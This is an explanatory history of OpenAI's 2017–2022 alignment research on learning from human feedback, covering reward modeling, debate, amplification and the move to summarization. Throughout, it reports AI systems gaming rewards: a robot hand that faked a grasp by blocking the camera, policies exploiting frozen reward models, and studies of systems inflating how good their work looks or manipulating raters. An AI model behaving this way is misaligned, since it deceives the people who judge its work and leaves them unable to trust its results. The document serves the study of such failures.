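# OpenAI's alignment research from human preferences to summarization, WebGPT and critiques, 2017–2022

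## What problem was OpenAI's alignment team trying to solve?

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained AI systems on human judgments of the systems' output. They started with video games and simulated robots, moved on to short passages of text, then summaries, and by 2022 had models writing critiques of summaries for people to use. Researchers now call the basic method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use it (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

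The people who developed the method at OpenAI had a longer-term aim. They worked on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and they expected machines to eventually take on work that no person could check unaided. They started with human feedback, for reasons that are easiest to see in a task anyone could check.

### A high score for bad work

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most useful tasks have no built-in score, so someone has to define one.

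*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate how AI systems cause accidents. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designer rewards it for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes to clean up. If the designer notices that a clean office usually goes with heavy use of bleach, and so rewards the use of bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The paper calls this reward hacking. The bleach case is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

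Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that even a competent designer may find it hard to prevent these failures by writing a better reward. The robot sees only part of the office, "clean" is an abstract idea that no sensor measures directly, and a complicated machine has many loopholes. Much of their case rested on thought experiments, but they also gave real examples. In one, an evolutionary search for a circuit that would keep time produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

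Automatic scores for language have the same weakness. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote that BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, is a poor stand-in for what readers want, and that a system that optimizes it directly produces degenerate output.

The owner of the office can see whether the floor is clean without writing down a rule. She could also clean the room herself and have the robot copy her, but some tasks are hard to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that nobody can easily demonstrate a movement for a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Judging is easier than programming or demonstrating because a person only has to recognize good work.

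### The feedback loop

Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to predict a person's judgments and used its predictions in place of most human judgments. The obvious method, having a person reward every attempt, would have taken far too much human time because the learning systems of that period needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

The policy first produces some outputs, such as short clips of a robot moving or several answers to one question. A person looks at two of them and says which is better, and researchers call that label a comparison. They train the second network, the reward model, on many comparisons so that it tends to give higher scores to the outputs people preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce outputs that score higher. The policy's outputs change as it learns, so people compare some of the new ones, and researchers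 use those labels to update the reward model. In the 2017 work, all these steps ran at the same time.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare two clips rather than score each one, because they found that people compare clips far more consistently than they assign absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had the same difficulty with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and asked people to pick the best of four passages.

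Leike and colleagues described this arrangement as separating what the system should achieve from how it should achieve it. The person judges results, and the learning algorithm determines which of thousands of small actions led to them. In principle, the system can therefore become better at a task than the person who trains it.

But the reward model is itself an automatic score, and it can still have loopholes even though people taught it by example instead of writing it by hand. Leike and colleagues reproduced a case from other 2018 work in which researchers froze a finished reward model for an Atari game and trained a new player against it. The player's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Fresh human labels are the natural remedy, since a person who sees the policy exploiting a loophole can mark the result down, but this works only if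 the person can tell that the result is bad.

### Work that people cannot check

Amodei and colleagues discussed a first version of this difficulty in 2016 under the name "scalable oversight." In their account, a designer can evaluate what she wants but can't do so often. If a robot cleans an office, for instance, the owner could judge its work correctly by inspecting everything for a few hours, and would notice that it had thrown out somebody's phone along with a stray candy wrapper. Nobody will spend those hours on every training attempt, so the robot learns from signs that are easier to check, such as whether the owner looks pleased or whether dirt is visible on the floor.

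They suggested showing the system the careful verdict on a small fraction of its attempts and letting it learn which easily observed signs predict that verdict, and when they do. A robot trained this way would have a reason not to hide dirt under the rug, since the owner's first impression would then no longer predict her considered one. One approach they listed was to train a model to predict the reward. The 2017 feedback loop does this, which reduces the number of time-consuming human judgments needed and so already answers part of the 2016 problem.

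On some tasks, a person would misjudge a machine's work however long she looked at it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called some tasks "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One person cannot do these tasks or take in enough information to judge whether a machine has done them well. Waiting for the results is possible in principle but very slow. They supposed that it would take ten years to learn each lesson from a new transit system.

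By 2021 OpenAI's researchers were using the term "scalable oversight" for this harder case as well. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to tasks that take people too long to evaluate or that demand specialized knowledge, such as checking a summary of an entire scientific subfield. The usual response is to check something easier, like the accuracy of each sentence taken alone, but the policy can then learn to satisfy that check without doing the task well. If people reward work because it looks good to them, they train the policy to produce work that looks good, whether or not it is. Christiano and colleagues similarly warned in 2018 that a system that maximizes users' reported satisfaction might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

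### Using AI systems to help the judge

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for getting past this limit. In each, AI systems help a person judge better, but the person still makes the final judgment.

Debate appeared first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks whichever gave the most true and useful information. In their running example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but doesn't need to, because the debate is zero-sum and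 each debater gains by raising whatever hurts the other's case most. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A mathematical argument suggests how much a weak judge might gain from debate. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and her opponent Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and soon they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved a general version for a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With perfect debaters, that judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains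 all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Without debaters, the same judge could only check proposed answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers can be verified quickly. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained debaters are not perfect.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reports a small experiment in which a network had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The network was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters could not fake a pixel, and the judge was not human, so the result is weak evidence about debates conducted in words.

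Later work on debate had mixed results. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people at OpenAI, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. They found that the dishonest side could build a long, complicated argument to which the honest side had no short reply, which they called an obfuscated argument. This directly challenges the claim about lies. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras noted that the original scheme could require an exponential amount of work from the honest debater, and they designed new rules that require only a polynomial amount. In tests on questions about a story, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported gains from longer debates in which the human judge could not read the story but could question the debaters.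 *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported gains with trained models as debaters and a language model as the judge. However, the judges in these studies lacked the text, which is different from being unable to understand it.

In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current AI system, and combines the answers. To compare two transit designs, she might ask one copy about costs, another about which neighborhoods each design serves badly, and another about risks. The person and the copies together should do somewhat better than a single copy alone, so the researchers train the system to predict the combined answer. Then they repeat the process with the improved system. At first the copies are no help and the system learns only what the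 person can answer alone, but each round lets it answer slightly harder questions. The collaboration need not be efficient, because the system can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

The 2018 experiments left open whether people can split real problems this way, as the paper acknowledges. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person. On these puzzles, amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These results are good evidence that the training process is stable.

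Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling in a 2018 paper. People first use the ordinary feedback loop to train an assistant on a task they can judge. That assistant helps them judge a second system on a harder task, the second system helps with a third, and so on. Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be impractical, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, and describe how the characters develop. People can judge each of these tasks, so they can train the assistants with the same feedback loop. Leike and colleagues regarded the scheme as a form of iterated amplification that uses a learned reward, whereas the experiments in the amplification paper used imitation.

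The scheme works only if evaluating the work is easier than doing it. Often it is, as with a mathematical puzzle whose solution takes a minute to check. Leike and colleagues conceded that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because hearing "yes" doesn't make the answer easier to check, and suggested asking for an explanation as well. They also worried that if the assistants overlook some aspect of the novel, the writer has no reason to get it right. A small mistake by the first assistant might also grow into a large one several stages later, and they did not know whether a well-designed process would dampen it.

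### Why start with the simple method?

Each of these proposals contains the ordinary feedback loop. Recursive reward modeling repeats that loop. Irving and colleagues expected that people would not have time to judge every debate, so they planned to have a learned predictor of human verdicts, like the one from 2017, judge most of them. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their amplification experiments, but suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward from the assisted person and train the system to maximize it. An assisted judgment takes even more human time than an ordinary one, because the person must also read a debate or manage a team of helpers. A lab that cannot train a system on a limited supply of ordinary judgments therefore could not make these proposals work.

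Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he worked on RLHF so that he and others could move on to fixing its deeper problems. He recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for "boring reasons," and so took no interest in those problems. He did not expect the simple method to be enough, because the consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to respond. He also thought that arguments about how the method would eventually fail were weaker than people supposed, and that building it would teach more.

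This recollection deserves some caution because it was written while critics were arguing that the work had mostly made AI products more useful and so sped up a dangerous technology. The 2017 paper gives a more modest motive, to communicate complex goals to learning systems without using too much human time. But the debate and amplification papers had already described the larger plan in 2018. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues cited all three proposals and wrote that natural language matters especially when an AI system must communicate back to a person to improve that person's supervision.

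### People and teams

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he considered starting with feedback generated by a program, to show that a practical amount would be enough. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that starting with human feedback would be more convincing. OpenAI produced the resulting paper jointly with DeepMind, where Jan Leike then worked.

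In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a language prototype with LSTMs, the neural networks commonly used for text before the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. They dropped it because it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and to have a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. He later wrote that both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

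Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. He wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the right systems to use. In 2018 he began building a larger team to do this. The team didn't finish its first project until 2019, partly because it had to write much of the software it needed while colleagues were still developing GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year.

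Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the group, which was called the Reflection team when it published its next summarization paper in 2020. Some members began applying the results to OpenAI's products, and that effort became a separate team, which Ryan Lowe ended up leading. Others turned to tasks where people need AI help with the parts. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had since joined OpenAI, took over. The author note on the September 2021 book-summarization paper credits the "OpenAI Alignment team" and lists both Christiano and Leike as its managers.

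Stiennon and colleagues wrote the 2020 summarization paper. Nakano and colleagues, largely from a different group at OpenAI, built WebGPT, a model that searches the web and cites what it finds. Saunders and colleagues trained models that write critiques.

| Year | Project | What people judged | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Learning from human preferences (Christiano and colleagues) | Short clips of games and simulated robots | OpenAI with DeepMind |
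| 2019 | Fine-tuning language models (Ziegler and colleagues) | Continuations of text, and summaries | Irving's language team |
| 2020 | Learning to summarize (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries of Reddit posts | Reflection team, under Christiano |
| 2021 | Summarizing books (Wu and colleagues) | Summaries of passages, and summaries of those summaries | Alignment team, under Leike and Christiano |
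| 2021 | WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | Answers with quotations from web pages | Largely a different OpenAI group |
| 2022 | Self-critiquing models (Saunders and colleagues) | Written critiques of summaries | Alignment team, under Leike |

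## What did the 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots show?

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a modern learning system could pick up a task from people's choices alone, with only a few hours of human time. They used Atari games and simulated robots. Both come with a score, which the researchers could hide during training and use afterwards to check what the policy had learned.

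An earlier version of the idea, TAMER, learned a reward model from scores that people gave its actions, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who published versions of it in 2012 and 2014. Akrour's team worked on much smaller problems, such as movements with four degrees of freedom, and described the behavior to the learning system with features they had chosen by hand. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and on Atari the reward model worked from the pixels on the screen. Akrour's team asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues cut the runs into short clips, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time.

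### From clips to a reward

A contractor saw two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell." The researchers threw out the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. Contractors received short instructions to "select the one in which better things happen." For one robot, this meant moving its center to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For the games, contractors first played for five minutes. Contractors took an average of three to five seconds to judge each pair.

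The researchers also removed other clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the game screen. They also removed the signal that a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, since that signal alone reveals a good deal about the task.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's total reward. Call the totals $R_A$ and $R_B$. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the probability of a person preferring clip A depends only on the difference between them:

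$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The formula gives 50% if the totals are equal, about 73% if A's total is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the odds that one beats the other.

The researchers trained the reward model by adjusting the network to make the choices people had actually made as probable as possible. A surprising choice changes the network more than an expected one, because the correction to the gap between two clips' scores is proportional to the probability the model had given to the rejected clip. Suppose the model scores clip A 2 points above clip B, which means it gives an 88% chance that the person will pick A and a 12% chance that she will pick B. With a step size of 1, if she picks A, the correction is 0.12 and the gap grows to 2.12. If she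 picks B, the correction is 0.88 and the gap shrinks to 1.12, so the model now gives A only a 75% chance. Since one network scores every clip, the correction also changes the rewards of clips that look similar.

People sometimes give a surprising answer by accident. If the model scored A 5 points above B, one accidental choice of B would produce a correction of 0.99 under the plain formula. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The same accident then produces a correction of only about 0.11, because a random answer is a more likely explanation than a wrong reward.

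The researchers usually trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged the results. To choose new comparisons, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions of the preferred clip varied most. People first compared clips from an untrained policy, which supplied 500 comparisons in the Atari games and a quarter of the total in the robot tasks. They then continued comparing clips throughout training, at a decreasing rate.

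The formula assumes that people add up the good things that happen in a clip, but they may instead judge how well the player is doing in the circumstances. A player that makes the best of a hopeless position can earn less reward in two seconds than one that wastes a winning position. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced an alternative formula based on regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reported that regret describes real human preferences better. The 2017 instructions may have reduced the problem, because contractors were told to ignore how the player had got into its situation and to judge only what they saw happen.

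### How well did it work?

| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors for six, an author for two | Close to training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Mixed: ahead of training on the true score in Enduro, stuck on the first level in Qbert |
| Backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Authors | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
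| Running on one leg, by a two-legged "cheetah" | 800 | Authors | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Authors | Stayed level for much of the game |

Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, 1,400 of these synthetic comparisons produced slightly better policies than training on the true score did. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behavior that usually comes just before a high score. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they were better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot standing upright.

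The robot tasks were a weaker test of the reward model than they seem, because the true scores were simple functions of positions, distances and speeds. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that a simpler method could have learned these functions.

The Atari games were a harder test, and the results were uneven. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the policy matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. It reached a similar level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human comparisons worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. The researchers attributed this to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace of work. Training with human comparisons went badly on Qbert, perhaps because its short clips are confusing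 to watch.

In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on people's choices beat the one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. A policy that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never overtakes a car, so it learns very little from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post about the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the Enduro result superhuman but wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper is less harsh, and reports real improvement on Breakout with synthetic comparisons. Each of the human results came from a single run, whereas the others were averages of three or five.

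### The backflip and the bill

The last three rows of the table are closest to the method's purpose because those tasks had no score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that accompanied the paper, described the backflip as simple to judge but hard to specify. The person spent less than an hour on it while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand. The robot trained with it also flipped, but they thought the result was much less elegant.

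These three behaviors had no score to check against, so the evidence for them is a set of videos. The people who chose the goals also supplied the comparisons, which is still common practice. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers acted as the two teachers of a simulated cheetah. Each gave 200 comparisons in under half an hour, and they presented the result as a demonstration of feasibility.

Christiano and colleagues reported that people had to watch less than 1% of the policy's behavior in the abstract of the full paper, but about 0.1% in the conference abstract. The higher figure fits the experiments better. In an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of the policy's 70 hours of behavior.

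The method had become cheap, which was the paper's best answer to people who thought human feedback was too expensive. The researchers estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours of work, or 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost roughly 25 dollars. Reducing the number of comparisons further would not have saved much.

### What went wrong

In one experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes did bizarre things to maximize that part. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over. Leike and colleagues explained in the DeepMind post that the policy continues to explore after the feedback ends, so the reward model has to predict rewards for situations that nobody has judged. If its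 predictions are too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

The researchers tested other parts of the method by removing them one at a time, using synthetic comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames, and training on comparisons worked much better than training on the clips' exact scores. On Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

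Choosing questions by disagreement did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that it brought no improvement and slowed training, so they went back to random pairs. In a later benchmark for this kind of learning, *B-Pref* (2021), however, questions chosen by uncertainty did better than the alternatives. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes disagreement as still popular for neural networks, where more exact measures of uncertainty take a lot of computation.

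Another failure appears in OpenAI's post but not in the paper. A simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The person watching could not judge depth and approved the behavior. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

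More feedback of the same kind would not have helped, because an honest, careful judge watching from that camera angle would have kept rewarding the fake grasp. To fix the problem, someone had to notice the trick and work out what the picture was missing.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) later formalized this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If people see everything and choose according to the formula above, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every sequence of events, up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. If people see only part of what happens, the same training finds the policy whose work looks best to them, given what they believe about the part they can't see. For the case where what happens fully determines what the person sees, Lang and colleagues proved that whenever the resulting policy is worse than the best one, it makes its work look better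 than it is, gives up real reward to make a good impression, or does both. They call the first of these deceptive inflation, though the proof doesn't require the system to intend any deception. The robot hand is an example, as is their own case of a software assistant that hides error messages from a user who takes a clean screen as good news.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons provide little information in games where an untrained policy never does anything worth preferring, such as Montezuma's Revenge, which has long and dangerous routes. Ibarz and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and OpenAI, therefore first trained the policy to imitate demonstrations recorded by a game tester, a technique called behavior cloning. They then continued training with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them synthetic.

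Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. On the exploration games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations had produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The paper also claims superhuman results on Pong and Enduro, but the human tester was not very good at either game and lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

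Changing the learning algorithm also made a large difference. Without demonstrations, the 2017 system scored 0 on Enduro with 5,500 synthetic comparisons, while the 2018 system scored 1,400 with 3,400 comparisons. On BeamRider, the 2018 system did much worse than the 2017 one. A poor score in these experiments therefore does not necessarily mean that the reward model was poor.

Human judges did clearly worse than the program on three games. They mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and their attempts to be helpful also backfired. In Pong and Breakout they favored clips in which the player hit the ball, so the policy could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalize, and the policy became passive. They also favored clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in some direction,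 which trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless movements. Similar guidance had helped with Enduro and the Ant robot in 2017, so its effect depended heavily on the task.

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the frozen-reward test described earlier, and the new policy's real score collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three of the nine games. They found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, and took this as a sign that continued human feedback protected effectively against it in Atari games.

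It protects the policy in training, but the reward model may still be an unreliable record of what people want, even if it has produced one good policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) repeated the frozen-reward test on the simulated cheetah with synthetic comparisons. When they trained the original policy for longer between rounds of labeling, it ended up running better, but new policies trained from scratch on its reward model did worse. They attributed this to most of the comparisons showing competent running, which taught the reward model little about the clumsy stages that every new policy goes through. These were simple environments, and the researchers did not claim that the same cause was at work in Atari. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that rewards repaired with human-style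 feedback could mostly train new policies, although performance in a glucose-monitoring task fell when training ran for much longer.

### Two seconds of video

The people in these experiments could nearly always see what they needed to judge the behavior, partly because the researchers had arranged it that way. The standard robot tasks penalize large forces at the joints, which nobody can see in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the true score. That was reasonable for a test of whether the method worked at all, but it removed a part of the task that people could not have judged. Apart from the accident with the robot hand, the experiments did not include tasks where the important facts are hidden or take hours to check, which are the tasks debate and iterated amplification were meant for.

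The experiments also used no language, either in the policies' outputs or in people's feedback. A comparison carries very little information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person making comparisons supplies only a few hundred bits an hour. Dario Amodei, one of the 2017 paper's authors, told The Register (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017) that the results were limited to very simple environments, and suggested that people might give feedback in words to convey more in less time. The DeepMind post made a similar suggestion. When OpenAI's researchers later worked with language, they still had people choose between outputs, which were now pieces of text.

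## Why was summarization chosen as a testbed?

In 2019, OpenAI's researchers argued for moving from games to language and tried several language tasks. In 2020, they concentrated on summarization and gave separate reasons for that choice. In hindsight, the most useful feature of summarization seems to be that a summary becomes harder to check as its source gets longer, but they didn't give this as a reason in either year.

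### Why language?

In the 2017 experiments, a two-second clip was enough to convey goals such as running to the right or flipping backwards. Ziegler and colleagues expected that outside simulations, people would have to give AI systems more complicated goals and would need words to express them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied their paper, used honesty as an example. A rule like "don't lie" doesn't apply to a policy that plays Pong, because the policy makes no statements. When a system produces text, people can mark it down for saying something false, so training can take account of the rule.

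Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling also depended on people and models communicating in words. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that the language models of 2019 were ready for full versions of these schemes, but they pointed to an experiment that year by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which debaters who quoted from a source text had already helped a question-answering system generalize.

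Irving (2019), the team's leader, had explained the plan in *Safety at OpenAI*, his slides for an April talk, five months before the paper appeared. He wrote that nobody had satisfactory formal definitions of qualities such as honesty, so the team would learn them by asking people questions. He warned that this might fail once AI systems were stronger than the people judging them, and that other AI systems would then have to help judge.

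There was also an engineering reason to use reinforcement learning, which scores text that the model itself produces. A language model that learns by imitation trains on text that people wrote. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and imitation doesn't train it to recover from them. Ziegler and colleagues thought dialogue especially needed reinforcement learning, because a long conversation gives a model more chances to drift into situations that its training text did not cover.

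In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalled that language had seemed the most important domain for studying both RLHF and alignment in general. By the time he wrote this, ChatGPT's success had made language look like the obvious choice, but the slides and the paper show that the team was already making the argument in 2019.

### Why summaries?

Ziegler and colleagues had models continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and summarize news articles or Reddit posts. They said they were interested in language tasks where good training examples were scarce and automatic scores were poor, but they gave no separate reason for choosing summarization.

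In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted to make "short-term progress" on training models to do what people actually want. They chose English summarization because it had a long research history and because they thought the quality of a summary was hard to measure without human judgment. OpenAI similarly wrote in the accompanying post that a good summary is difficult to define without asking people.

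One of OpenAI's examples shows the difficulty of summarizing. A 20-year-old man asked Reddit for advice about his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. He mentioned that he had once had a girlfriend for three years but they had never gone on dates. His own summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship." Someone who read only this would probably think he was dating again after a breakup. The model trained on human feedback wrote that he was going on his first ever date and cycling to the beach.

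The standard automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, counts how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. It doesn't measure whether the reference is misleading. If the man's own summary is the reference, ROUGE gives credit for repeating the misleading phrase about a relationship and none for the word "cycling," which the reference doesn't contain.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE agreed with their labelers, the contractors who compared the summaries. When both summaries came from models trained only by imitation, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one the labelers preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. So ROUGE was least informative about the best summaries, where researchers trying to improve a model further would most need a reliable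 metric.

People don't fully agree about which summaries are better. In the 2020 project, researchers who compared the same two summaries chose the same one 73% of the time. In 2019, researchers had agreed about 60% of the time on which of four summaries was best, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. One summary might leave out an important point while another contains a small mistake, and reasonable people weigh those faults differently. This made summarization a realistic test of learning from human judgment, but it also meant the data would contain some disagreement however carefully people worked.

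Summarization's long research history also had practical benefits. Other groups had already trained summarizers to maximize ROUGE, so the team had an existing method to compare with its own. In 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of news summaries. Large collections of text with summaries were also available, including about three million Reddit posts whose authors had summarized them. The team could train a model to imitate these summaries before asking people to compare the summaries it produced.

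Finally, nobody was harmed if the summarizer learned something strange, and the researchers could usually see what had gone wrong by reading its output. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that when a summarizer makes up facts, its errors are "fairly low-risk and easy to spot." A labeler had to read only one post and two summaries of fewer than 48 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).

### Easy to check, but possible to make harder

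The last advantage fits poorly with the team's larger aim of supervising work that people are unable to judge. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that anyone can notice an inaccurate summary of a news article by reading the article. A judge who can do that does not need a debate or a team of AI assistants. The 2020 project could therefore show whether people's judgments would train a better summarizer, but not how to supervise work that is too hard for them to judge.

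The researchers saw short summaries as a first step toward tasks that people can't easily evaluate, which particularly interested them. They expected more capable systems to make more subtle and more dangerous mistakes.

Summarization turned out to be a good first step because its difficulty can be adjusted by changing the length of the text. A person can check a summary of a Reddit post in a few minutes. The news articles in the 2020 project were more than twice as long as the posts. The books that Wu and colleagues used in 2021 averaged over 100,000 words, which takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. The team estimated that each piece of training data would cost more than 50 times as much if people had to read the whole book before writing or judging a summary.

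Whether the text is a passage or a whole book, the model writes a shorter version and a person compares two results. Wu and colleagues used one model and one format to summarize passages of a novel, then to summarize those summaries until they had a summary of the whole book. If the researchers had instead moved from backflips to economic policy, they would have had to change the model, the instructions and the people comparing results, and it would have been hard to tell which change caused a new problem.

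Length makes a summary harder to judge only because the source takes longer to read. Almost anyone who reads the language can judge a summary of a novel after enough hours, but judging a summary of a scientific subfield also takes years of training. Methods that save reading time might not help someone who wouldn't understand the text even after reading it.

It is unclear from the record whether the team saw the value of longer texts from the start. Its members planned to reach harder tasks, as Christiano's early plan for an amplification prototype shows. But Irving's slides of April 2019 explained amplification and debate through question answering and did not mention summaries. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 paper listed adjustable length among its reasons for choosing summarization. When OpenAI gave an example in 2020 of outputs that people can't easily evaluate, it chose answers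 that would take a lot of research to verify.

By the autumn of 2020, the team was putting about 60% of its effort into models that summarized more text than its labelers had time to read. So by around the time their paper on short summaries came out, the researchers had recognized that summarization could also provide harder tasks. A year later, OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explicitly presented book summarization as a test of alignment techniques for work that is hard to evaluate. The researchers probably always meant to move to harder tasks, and noticed while working on summaries that they could do so without leaving summarization. They may have planned this earlier, since nothing they published at the time rules it out.

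### What else could they have used?

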